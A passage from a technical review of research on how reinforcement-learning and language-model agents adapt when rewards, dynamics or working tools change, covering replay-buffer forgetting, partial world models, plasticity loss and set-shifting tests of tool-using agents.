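The predicted reward for T1 falls below 2, the reward at T2, only when less than a third of the samples are old. In a later experiment with the same arm, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1 at the end of phase 2, as it would if half the samples were old, so an agent with this model still has a reason to prefer T1. In the 2022 study, DreamerV2 with a large buffer kept going to the worse target even after much longer training in phase 3.

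Emptying the buffer causes the opposite problem. When the researchers cleared it at the start of phase 2, DreamerV2 learned the correct reward for T1, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. All its new data came from the zone, and training on them overwrote what it had learned about other places, including the reward at T2, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The agent failed even with help that the test normally does not allow, since clearing the buffer required the researchers to tell it when the task had changed.

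Wan's team avoided all four problems with a simpler agent, which they built by modifying a version of Dyna that uses linear functions instead of neural networks. Each situation activates only a few of the agent's features, so learning about one place hardly affects predictions about others. The original version failed because it planned from combinations of features that matched no real situation. The modified version planned from situations it had actually visited, and it adapted in Mountain Car even when half the actions had a random effect. It needed a large store of past situations to do this, but old situations do no harm as starting points for planning if the model that predicts their consequences is up to date.

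The same approach failed with neural networks. Even with the best settings, which used a large buffer and gave extra weight to rewarded experiences, the model's estimate of the reward at T2 became inaccurate, and with longer training the model forgot this reward completely.

### Forgetting only what has changed

An agent with a neural network therefore has to discard the old rewards near T1 while keeping its experience from everywhere else. An ordinary replay buffer deletes its oldest experience when it is full. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) instead delete the oldest experience from the neighbourhood of the new one, once that neighbourhood has reached a set limit. In the S1 and S2 example, a new reward of 1 at S5 would replace an old reward of 10 at S5 and leave the records of S6 unchanged.

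The agent first learns which states are neighbours. It acts at random and trains a network to give similar representations to states one action apart and different ones to other states. It then treats two states as neighbours if the distance between their representations is below a threshold.

With this buffer, Dyna with neural networks adapted in Mountain Car and in a small grid presented as an image. In Mountain Car, the buffer held about 30,000 experiences at the end. The best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million, and the agent using it still failed to adapt. In the grid, agents with the largest ordinary buffers briefly came close to the best return in phase 2, while they had enough new data about T1 and enough old data about other places. Their performance then declined as experience from the zone crowded out the rest, so an experiment that ended early would have wrongly classed them as adaptive.

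PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences, so deleting single steps would leave gaps. The researchers instead kept the sequences but blanked out the old reward, so the agents could still learn how the arm moves. Both agents then adapted in the arm task. DreamerV2 also adapted when the targets changed position from one episode to the next.

These results show that the 2022 failures were not inherent in deep world models. But Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only reward changes, in tasks that were easy to explore. In the arm task with fixed targets, for example, the agent needed only about 25 actions on average to reach a target. If the transitions changed, the agent would learn the wrong movements from the old sequences, and the distances between states might change too.

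### Separate models for separate places

In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024), the agent divides its model as well as its data. It explores at random, groups states by the rewards it finds, and keeps a separate partial model for each group. In these tests it always formed three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. A classifier detects rewards that do not fit the known groups. When the reward in one group drops from 4 to 1, the agent discards that group's data and retrains only that group's model.

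Separate models took three times as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent. A shared-network version separates only the parts that predict reward and needs about as much memory and computing time as the ordinary agent. Both versions of Dyna with partial models adapted in Mountain Car and the image grid, much faster than the agent with local forgetting. PlaNet and Dreamer with the shared-network version had the same advantage in the arm tasks.

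The test suits this method unusually well because the change affects exactly one of the groups. If a new reward appeared somewhere in the large region that previously had none, the agent would probably assign it to the group for "everywhere else" and discard the reward data for most of the environment. The method also depends on thorough exploration at the start.

Alver and colleagues also designed two harder versions of the test. In LoCA1, random noise affects every reward. LoCA2 adds a change in transitions in phase 2, when the zone around T1 becomes slippery and the agent slips with probability 0.2. The pattern of results was similar in both.

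However, LoCA2 is a weak test of adaptation to new transitions. The agent should avoid T1 after the change anyway, so it doesn't need to know that the ground there is slippery. The lighter version of partial models still adapts, although it freezes its transition model in phase 2 and so cannot learn about the slipping. A stronger test would change where a distant path leads, as when S3 and S4 swap destinations.

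All versions of LoCA also make the agent's usual destination worse, so they do not test whether it detects an improvement elsewhere. The 2025 thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* reports that DreamerV2 kept taking a long route to its goal after a shorter route across lava became available. The long route still worked, so the agent gathered no new data about the lava. Its world model still predicted harm there, and its policy, which learned only from imagined experience, never changed.

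Another approach is to have the agent infer which task it currently faces. Gospodinov, Shaj and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive World Models*, trained the original Dreamer to control simulated bodies while the target speed or the required skill kept changing. Dreamer failed in every case. A modified version, which summarised its recent experiences, including their rewards, and fed the summary into its model and policy, largely solved the problem. But this agent met such changes throughout its training, whereas a LoCA agent has no earlier training on the kind of change it faces.

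### What MuZero's model can evaluate

To adapt, an agent has to evaluate behaviour that it used to avoid, such as walking to T2. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how well MuZero's model does this when nothing in the environment changes. They trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence would actually earn.

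MuZero's predictions were accurate for short action sequences but became worse with length, even when the actions came from its own policy. The errors were larger for sequences that this policy was unlikely to choose. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training were also inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. Searching further ahead in a model will not help the agent find a better policy if the model's predictions do not show that the policy is better.

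The researchers then let the agents plan with the learned model without the policy network that normally directs the search. They also removed the value network and estimated values by acting at random inside the model. This removed the value errors that had spoiled Hamrick and colleagues' undirected search, so any difference in performance between the learned model and a perfect one must come from the model. In the pole task, the undirected search worked somewhat with the learned model, but much worse than with a perfect one. In the landing task and Breakout, it failed completely with the learned model.

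When the policy network directed the search again, planning improved on the policy alone in the pole and landing tasks, but by much less than planning with a perfect model did. It did not improve on the policy in Breakout. He and colleagues conclude that the policy network keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate. This helps in a stable task but could be a handicap after the task changes.

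The Mountain Car results fit this explanation. MuZero can add random noise to the probabilities that direct the first step of its search. Raising the noise setting from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced regret from 5,930 to 2,240. Regret rose to 4,350 at 0.4, and from 0.6 upwards MuZero no longer found the right policy. A broader search seems to help an agent adapt only until it depends too heavily on the model's wrong predictions.

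### Newer world models

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 have since replaced the agents in these studies as standard methods. A search found no LoCA results for either, so whether they would pass is unknown. The 2024 study of partial models cites DreamerV3, but its baselines and settings come from the earlier work on DreamerV2.

The closest test of DreamerV3, in Yang's *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026), changes the dynamics instead of the reward. A simulated two-legged body learned to walk, and then gravity doubled or the motors lost half their strength. Yang compared three responses: continuing training as before, discarding the old data but keeping the model, and restarting the part of the model that predicts movement. The table shows average returns.

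| Change | Frames since the change | Continue training | Discard old data | Restart the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled gravity | First 30,000 | 268 | 323 | 171 |
| Doubled gravity | Next 60,000 | 256 | 459 | 441 |
| Weaker motors | First 30,000 | 172 | 278 | 183 |
| Weaker motors | Next 60,000 | 173 | 467 | 440 |

DreamerV3 agents that continued training with their old data did not recover after the change. Discarding the data helped, but returns stayed at about half their earlier level of roughly 900. When gravity rose by only 50%, the agent that kept its data returned to about 900, while the agent that discarded its data levelled off at about 716. Old data therefore hurt DreamerV3 only when the change was severe enough to make the data useless. These figures come from three runs on one walking task, all starting from the same trained agent.

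In the walking task, the new gravity affects the agent wherever it goes, so the agent does not have to revise its choices in places it has not revisited. Yang's method would probably fail LoCA. It detects changes from errors in predicting movement, so it might not detect a lower reward at T1. If it did, the agent would keep only its latest 10,000 experiences. In phase 2 these would soon all come from the zone, and the model would probably forget T2, as DreamerV2 did after the researchers cleared its buffer.

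Other recent work has also focused on changes in dynamics. The agent in *AdaJEPA* (2026) updates its world model after each action and then replans. One small update per step restored much of its performance after changes in the dynamics or in how the scene looked. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a model car needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to a single change in its dynamics and about 40,000 to adapt from simulation to the real world. The researchers leave changes in reward to future work.

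A deployed agent would also have to find the changed reward itself, whereas in LoCA the experimenter repeatedly places the agent next to it and restarts the episode. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should test lifelong learning without such resets, since an agent's own policy determines what it gets to observe. A deployed agent whose route never passes T1 would not find out that the reward there had changed, however well it could plan.

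## Why does old behaviour survive further training?

An agent can keep training after a change and still do badly. Suppose it has played a million rounds since the reward at S5 fell and still earns little. It may have stopped trying S2. It may try S2 but have lost plasticity, meaning that further training hardly changes its network. Or it may show catastrophic forgetting, adapting to each new condition but failing whenever an old one returns.

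Reward alone does not tell these problems apart, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Resetting part of a network, for example, makes it easier to train but also erases knowledge. Each problem needs its own measurement:

| Problem | Measurement | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Too little exploration | Record how much the agent's actions vary, then increase the variation | Learning resumes |
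| Loss of plasticity | Train the current network and a fresh one on the same new targets | The current network learns less |
| Forgetting | Test the agent on an earlier condition before it can retrain | Performance has fallen since it last trained there |

The first two are hard to separate in reinforcement learning because the agent's changing policy also changes the data it learns from, as *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) points out.

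### A fresh network with the same data

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to separate them. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an actor-critic method that learns from a replay buffer. An agent that updated its networks nine times per step performed poorly. The researchers then gave its stored experience to a newly initialised agent, which improved rapidly and came close to the best performance. The failing agent had evidently collected useful data but could no longer learn from them. (The new agent also gathered experience of its own, so the old data might not have been enough alone.)

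Nikishin and colleagues attributed the failure to overfitting on early experience. In an extreme test, an agent collected 100 steps of experience and updated its networks on them 100,000 times. It had not recovered after almost a million further steps. To counter this, they reinitialised the last layers of the networks, or all the layers, at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Across a set of simulated control tasks, this raised SAC's typical score from 501 to 656.

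The replay buffer lets the agent recover within a few thousand steps after its network is reset, and emptying the buffer as well was very harmful. But if the buffer is full of old rewards, the fresh network will learn the outdated habit again.

### Proposed causes and remedies

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers proposed several other causes. Some units in a network come to output zero for every input. Their gradients are then zero too, so training cannot revive them. Weights also tend to grow, so an update of a given size changes them proportionally less. The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, keeps running averages of past gradients that may suit an earlier task. Researchers counter these problems with L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights; Shrink and Perturb, which scales all weights down and adds noise; and Continual Backprop, which reinitialises a small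 share of little-used units.

None of these causes explains every case. In *AltNet*, Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026) note that Lyle and colleagues found counterexamples to each proposed indicator, and they treat the underlying cause as unknown. Their method improves on the ordinary reset, which leaves an untrained network in control. Performance then collapses for a while, which could be dangerous on a real robot. AltNet keeps two networks with a shared replay buffer. One acts and learns, while the other only learns. At fixed intervals, the algorithm resets the acting network and switches control to the other, so a freshly reset network never acts.

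The table shows average scores over all of training on four simulated control tasks, with ten runs per task. The ensemble method keeps several networks and resets one at a time, but a recently reset network can influence the choice of action.

| Method | One update per step | Four updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without resets | 430 | 409 |
| SAC with ordinary resets | 467 | 565 |
| Ensemble with resets | 510 | 585 |
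| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

AltNet did almost as well when the researchers shrank its two networks to the combined size of one SAC network, so the gain does not come from extra capacity. Resets helped because the agent's data shifts even in a fixed task, as its policy leads it to new states and its value targets move as its estimates improve. The tasks never changed, so the experiment does not show how quickly AltNet would drop an old choice after a reward changed.

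Maheshwari and colleagues infer plasticity from performance. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure it directly with a probe adapted from earlier work. They take the network's current outputs, add a random offset to each, and train the network for a fixed number of steps to produce the shifted outputs. Then

plasticity = (loss before − loss after) / loss before

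Each offset is the sine of a random angle, so the average squared error starts at about 0.5 whatever the network has learned. Plasticity is 0.8 if training reduces the error to 0.1, but only 0.1 if the error falls to 0.45.

They applied the probe to SAC agents that controlled three simulated bodies while random noise disturbed their observations or actions. On the four-legged robot, most runs that learned nothing had also lost nearly all their plasticity, and noisier observations made this more common. Plasticity fell fastest early in training. Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with observation noise but not with action noise. On the easiest task, which used a walking body, noise left the networks more plastic on average, and more plastic networks did slightly worse.

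In the most difficult setting, though, the main problem was that value estimates grew without limit. Training on targets that are far too high may itself make a network lose plasticity, so a low score on the probe does not show that lost plasticity started the failure. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that for SAC in noisy environments, keeping value learning stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early data.

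### When the agent has stopped exploring

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that much apparent plasticity loss comes from too little variation in the agent's actions. They studied Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. For continuous actions such as joint movements, PPO commonly draws each action from a bell curve. A network sets the mean, μ, and a separate learned number, σ, sets the spread. σ can shrink too early in training, so the agent takes nearly the same action every time it is in a given state.

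A small σ also makes the network harder to train. For an action a, the gradient of its log probability with respect to the mean is

(a − μ) / σ²

A typical action lies about σ from the mean, so the gradient is about 1/σ in size. Grieco and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the gradients of PPO's full objective grow at least this fast as σ shrinks, and that its curvature grows like 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become about 10 times larger and curvature about 100 times larger. A learning rate that was safe before can then ruin the policy. Other researchers had interpreted such changes as signs of a damaged network.

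The researchers tested the idea on Slippery Ant, a standard benchmark for plasticity loss in which a four-legged robot has to keep walking while the friction of the ground changes abruptly every two million steps. Across 100 runs, ordinary PPO collapsed, and so did its σ. L2 regularisation prevented both collapses. They then trained PPO without the regularisation but forced σ to follow the course it had taken in the regularised runs. The rewards were comparable to those in the regularised runs, and the final policies were equally good when tested without random variation in their actions. Adding Continual Backprop to L2 regularisation, which had looked best in earlier work, gave about 20 per cent less reward in this noise-free test.

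In another experiment, σ collapsed as usual, but the learning rate was lowered in proportion to σ². The agent no longer collapsed, but its reward stalled slightly above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000. Stable updates were evidently not enough for the agent to adapt. Lack of exploration is one likely reason, although a learning rate a hundred times smaller could also slow adaptation on its own.

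The clearest case is a robot arm with seven joints. After training it to reach target positions, the researchers locked the first joint and continued training in simulation. Some agents had σ, which sets how much their actions vary, reset to its starting value. They solved the altered task within 100 iterations, far ahead of agents without a reset. On a real arm with 50 targets, the reset policy scored 0.045 on average, and the three others scored between −0.009 and −0.013. The reset didn't change the network's weights, so its success shows that the network could still learn. Before the reset, the network had lacked either varied actions to learn from or updates of a manageable size.

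Grieco and colleagues say that σ can fully explain the success of the remedies they tested. That is reasonable for L2 regularisation in Slippery Ant, but it cannot explain plasticity loss in general, because networks also lose plasticity in supervised learning, where there are no actions to explore. σ is still the first thing to check when a PPO agent has stopped adapting, since recording it takes almost no effort.

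### Does the loss come from abrupt changes?

The friction in Slippery Ant changes abruptly, as do the conditions in most other tests of plasticity. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, investigated whether the abruptness itself causes the loss of plasticity. In their main experiment, a network had to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, with new labels drawn for each task. When the tasks switched abruptly, the network's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to chance within 50 tasks.

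In the gradual version, the old labels faded until every label was equally likely, and then the new ones faded in. When each transition took 50 small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Two large steps helped much less. Liu and Mou found similar results in language tasks when they gradually changed the mixture of old and new examples.

One explanation is that a small change in the task moves the best nearby weights only slightly, so training can follow them, whereas a large change can leave the network stuck in a poor solution. This has been proved for a simplified case in which the weights start near a bowl-shaped minimum of the loss and each task change slightly stretches or rotates the loss surface around it.

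The experiment varies little besides how abruptly the task changes, so it is good evidence that abrupt changes worsen plasticity loss in supervised learning. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, where the agent's own learning keeps changing its data. Bordne and Biedenkapp's SAC agents lost plasticity on tasks that never switched, so abrupt task switches cannot be the only cause.

### When stability matters more

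In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) studied reinforcement learning in environments that change gradually. In one, an agent looked for coloured boxes in four rooms with a slippery floor, where the chance that a random action would replace the chosen one drifted between 0 and 45 per cent in a noisy wave. In the other, four simulated bodies learned to walk or run while their mass drifted.

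Chua and colleagues compared two kinds of remedy. They tried to restore plasticity by resetting the last layer halfway through training or, for the simulated bodies, by using Continual Backprop. They tried to protect old knowledge with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered earlier, or synaptic consolidation, which ties the network to slowly changing copies of its weights. The protective methods did better in both environments. Continual Backprop generally did no better than the unmodified agent, and its performance collapsed completely on the humanoid body. They conclude that instability was the main problem.

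Synaptic consolidation plausibly improves learning by reducing forgetting. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) describes how gradients for a new task can increase the error on an old one, which harms performance in a drifting environment if old conditions return. They do return when the drift follows a wave, so an agent that remembers them has an advantage. But Chua and colleagues found that synaptic consolidation also improved learning when the drift did not repeat regularly.

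The experiments, each with five runs, do not show that the networks stayed plastic. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure plasticity directly. A reset also erases useful knowledge, so it can do more harm than good even when the network has become hard to change. In the four rooms, the rewards for the green and yellow boxes swapped abruptly between tasks, so the change was not entirely smooth.

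These results conflict less with the earlier success of resets than they seem to, because resets helped agents that had overfitted their early data on fixed tasks, while protection helped agents whose conditions kept drifting. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is still an open question how far forgetting depends on the difference between tasks. A designer who does not know what kind of change to expect would do better to run the probe and retest old conditions before choosing a remedy.

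### Fast and slow successor features

The best agent in most of these tests applied synaptic consolidation to successor features, the stored predictions from which an agent can compute values for different rewards. Chua and colleagues' agent keeps a chain of copies of the network that makes these predictions. It chooses actions using the fastest-changing copy, which learns from each new experience. After every update, neighbouring copies move towards each other, and copies further down the chain move more slowly.

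With only two copies, the rule for each weight would be

fast ← fast + a(slow − fast)

slow ← slow + b(fast − slow)

Suppose both copies of a weight are at 1, a is 0.1 and b is 0.01. A burst of unusual experience pushes the fast copy to 2. If the unusual experience then stops, the two copies converge at about 1.09, so the burst has little lasting effect. If it continues, it keeps pushing the fast copy up, and the slow copy gradually follows.

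Chains with six or nine slower copies worked better than chains with three. Enlarging the other agents' networks did not match the result. Consolidating ordinary action values worked best when the body's mass changed little, but successor features did better as the changes grew. This differs from the usual benefit of successor features, because the changes in mass altered the effects of actions, so the predictions themselves had to change.

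The slow copies would also make the agent slower to adapt to a permanent change, because they keep pulling its predictions towards the old ones. Chua and colleagues did not test a permanent change. In the rooms, the rewards swapped and later swapped back, and the agent could adapt to part of the swap by adjusting its reward weights, which lie outside the chain.

### Old goals after successful retraining

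An agent can keep an old preference even when it explores enough and learns its new task well. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained PPO agents to reach an object in randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes. Each object had a colour and a shape. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and each move that did not reach it gave a reward of −0.1.

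Researchers trained twelve agents on one goal each, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each agent on eight possible second goals, which gave 96 more agents, 108 in total. Each stage lasted three million steps. Afterwards, the researchers put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. The 24 objects, some in colours and shapes the agents had never seen, made 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

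Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two objects, so its choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1 more than B, the agent should choose A 73 per cent of the time. If B also scores 1 more than C, it should choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. Leaving out near-ties, their predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time. This average also covers 190 agents that had trained with an additional, unrewarded object in the maze. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even among unfamiliar objects.

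Those preferences reflected all of the training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Shape generally influenced choices more than colour, and the cross had the strongest effect.

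Brown and Young predict preferences from training history with a method they call latent policy gradients. Instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters, it tracks ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a target. In a simplified version, where all features are equally easy to learn and do not affect each other, each of the goal's two features changes by

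(target − current value of the goal) / 2

With a target of 2 and every feature starting at 0, this gives:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, red is already worth 1 when the agent first meets the red cross, so only 1 of the reward is left to learn, and red and the cross each gain half of it. Psychologists who study animal conditioning call this effect blocking. The diamond's value stays at 1 because nothing in the second stage changes it. The red diamond is now worth 2.5 and the red cross 2, so this simplified agent would still prefer the old goal, although it has fully learned to reach the new one.

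The full method also estimates how quickly agents learn each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. It uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. It predicted the more popular object in 87.71 per cent of cases, compared with 77.28 per cent for a version that used only the last stage. A version that used both stages but left out their order reached 87.10 per cent, so order matters little overall, although it has a clear effect when goals share a feature. The full method's accuracy fell to 79.03 per cent when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. It worked reasonably well when they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the preferences of agents with two.

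Brown and Young link the persistence and blocking of values to loss of plasticity. Their own model suggests a simpler explanation, in which the network is still fully able to change. Some agents lost little reward when the goal switched, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued, so training had little to correct. The 108 agents never met the old goal during the second stage unless it was also the new one, so they never learned that it no longer gave reward. Similarly, the temporal-difference learner never corrects the value of S1 unless it visits that state.

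Further training of the same kind would therefore not remove the old preference. In the model, placing the old goal in the maze as an unrewarded alternative to the new goal would lower the values of the features that the two goals do not share and that belong to the old one. The experiments used one training method, one kind of network and a single run for each training history, so it is unknown how well this works in larger systems.

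## Do language-model agents drop routines that stop working?

Brown and Young's maze agents kept an old preference because nothing in their later training corrected it. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools such as a calendar or a command line. Its weights usually do not change while it works, so it can adapt only through its context, which is the text it receives before each step, including its instructions, earlier tool calls and their results.

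A routine can be in an agent's weights or build up in its context. A coding agent has a routine in its weights if it calls a library function the way its training data did, even though a newer version of the library has changed that function. The context can override such a routine, but only more training can remove it. A routine can build up in the context when an agent has called the same calendar tool 20 times, because the record of those calls can make it more likely to call that tool again. This routine disappears when a new session starts with an empty context.

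### When the working tool changes without warning

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as colour, that changes without warning. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) gave the test to language models. Most models made more errors from sticking to the old rule than errors of other kinds, while people did the reverse.

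*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the idea to agents that schedule meetings. The agent has three groups of five tools for finding a free time. The tools all take the same inputs and do the same job, but only one group works at a time, and calls to the others return a failure with no explanation. Group A works for the first 15 requests, or turns, and group B for the next 25. The session then splits into three copies. A works again in the first, C works for the first time in the second, and B keeps working in the third, which is the control. After 25 turns, each copy splits again in the same way and runs for another 25, so a full run lasts 90 turns.

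Four models each did this 16 times. The table shows the percentage of turns after the first split on which they completed the task. The last column shows the approximate share of all stretches between changes in which the agent called the same combination of groups every turn.

| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time | Single routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 | 9 |
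| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 | 50 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 | 66 |

Two patterns explain most of these results. Some agents keep using one group of tools after it fails. In one run, DeepSeek chose A at the start and was still calling two A tools on every turn long after A had stopped working. It wrote that all its calls had failed, took a meeting time from a time-zone tool instead, and drafted the email without ever trying C. GPT-5.5 more often called several groups on the same turn. These usually included the working group, so the task succeeded but took extra calls.

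Ye's main score, set-shifting accuracy, penalises both patterns. It is calculated by taking the share of calls that go to the working group in the stretch after each change, then multiplying these shares together. An agent that makes half its calls to the working group in each of two stretches scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even if it completes every task.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had just succeeded, to switch groups as soon as it failed, and not to mix groups. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, but MiMo's rose only from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini's from 0.25 to 0.32. GPT-5.5's gain overstates how much better it adapted, because it had already been completing most of the tasks and could improve its accuracy just by no longer calling unnecessary groups. DeepSeek's gain is better evidence of adaptation. With the instruction, it never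 left out group C when C became the working group, which it had previously done on 36 per cent of turns.

These models date from the first half of 2026, and OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have all released newer ones since. The test also used tools that never failed while their group was working, so a single failure was enough to show that something had changed.

### How much evidence should it take to switch?

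A real tool sometimes fails by chance, so an agent that switched after every failure would often abandon a good one. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a game in which the right number of failures to accept before switching is known exactly. The agent has a key and a hammer to open a locked chest. Normally the key works 80 per cent of the time and the hammer never works. In a changed world the key never works and the hammer always does. When the key fails, the agent sees the same message in both worlds.

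Let ν be the chance, before any attempt, that the chest has changed. After k failures of the key, that chance is

P(changed) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ)

where 0.2 is the chance that a good key fails. With ν = 5 per cent, the probability rises to 21 per cent after one failure, 57 per cent after two and 87 per cent after three. If the agent has one attempt left, the hammer wins with probability P and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − P), so the hammer is the better bet once P exceeds about 44 per cent. The agent should try the key twice and then switch.

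The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted player. After each failure, this player switched with exactly the probability the formula gives. They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only winning. The table shows how often, in per cent, the 18 models chose the hammer on average.

| Chance of a changed chest | Failures of the key | Formula | Before reinforcement learning | After |
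|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21 | 22 | 10 |
| 5% | 2 | 57 | 56 | 77 |
| 30% | 1 | 68 | 67 | 84 |

Before reinforcement learning, the models hedged between the key and the hammer, as the scripted player did. Afterwards, they chose the better option more often, whichever it was. They became more likely to retry a reliable key after one failure and to switch to the hammer after two. Reinforcement learning therefore did not entrench the use of the key, even though most winning games use it.

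### Why rare switches become rarer

This worked only because the models already switched fairly often at the right time. In other training sets, a second scripted player played most of the games and kept trying the key until it had failed four times. Depending on the set, the hammer then followed two failures in as many as one decision in 23 or as few as one in 23,000. At one in 23, nine out of ten runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. At one in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did, and reinforcement learning reduced the small probability that the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half.

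This happens because the learning method, GRPO, compares each attempt at a chest with the average reward for a group of attempts at the same chest. If the chest has changed and every attempt uses the key, they all fail, none does better than average, and the model learns nothing. If the chest is normal, some attempts fail by bad luck and others succeed, often by trying the key again, so the model learns to persist with the key.

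Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would learn to switch. If a single attempt at a given changed chest has a probability q of switching in time and winning, a group of N attempts contains at least one such success with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

The expected number of successful groups in a run is the sum of these probabilities over all its groups, calculated using the model as it was before reinforcement learning. One run in ten learned to switch when this number was about 10, half did when it was about 35, and nine in ten did when it was about 80.

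The number of groups matters more than the number of attempts. A budget of 102,400 attempts allows 25,600 groups of 4 or 400 groups of 256. If one chest in 20 has changed, only about 20 of the 400 groups include a changed chest, so the run cannot have many more than 20 successful groups. Only one of ten runs with groups of 256 learned to switch, compared with nine of ten with groups of 4. Showing each of the same 400 problems eight times raised the number of runs that learned to switch from one to all ten.

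The game had nine rules like the one for the chest, and agents usually learned to switch tools on all of them or none. Of the 210 runs that varied how rare the switch was, 138 produced agents that switched on none of the rules, 53 on all nine and 19 on only some. In one successful run, the agent never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules but learned to switch there too, so it had evidently learned something general, such as "after the usual tool fails, try the other one".

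A switch that seems impossible to learn may just need more training. Where agents switched at only one decision in 232, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues increased the training budget four- and eightfold. Of 20 runs, 15 then learned to switch, almost exactly as predicted from the count. Restarting from the original model discarded a run's progress. A strong penalty for departing from the starting model, like the one that keeps an agent near its default policy, raised the number of successful groups needed by about half.

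Because the models were small and specially trained, the researchers knew what the models had seen and what they should have done, neither of which is known for a commercial model. The experiment can therefore show that reinforcement learning can make an agent either more or less willing to switch, and why. But the figure of 35 is specific to this game and training method. The models had at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 words. A large model has been trained on many examples of trying something else after a failure, so it may begin well above the threshold for ordinary switches and below it for unusual ones. The researchers found that OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, switched after one failure 95 per cent of the time for weakly learned rules and 74 per cent for strongly learned ones. They could not train it on the game because it made too many invalid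 moves.

### Breaking an assumption behind a known solution

Larger agents also carry assumptions from training into practical work. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested this with agents that work by typing commands in a terminal. Their system, AGNI, takes a task that GPT-5.5 has solved and changes a condition the solution relied on. If the solution saved a file in a certain folder, for example, AGNI might make that folder read-only. The instructions and the grading stay the same. The researchers kept an altered task only if the original solution failed and another one worked.

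Seven models attempted each original and altered task five times. On the easiest of three task sets, average success fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent. On the other two, it fell from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent and from 56.2 to 39.8 per cent. Success on the original tasks was a poor guide to success on the altered ones. In the easiest set, GPT-5.4-mini solved more of the original tasks than DeepSeek-V4-Flash (94.5 against 89.4 per cent) but fewer of the altered ones (61.9 against 74.2 per cent).

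Each attempt began with a fresh context, so the agents' assumptions came from training rather than from a routine built up on the task. Some of the drop may also be due to the extra step that a read-only folder requires, which makes the task harder even for an agent that expects the restriction.

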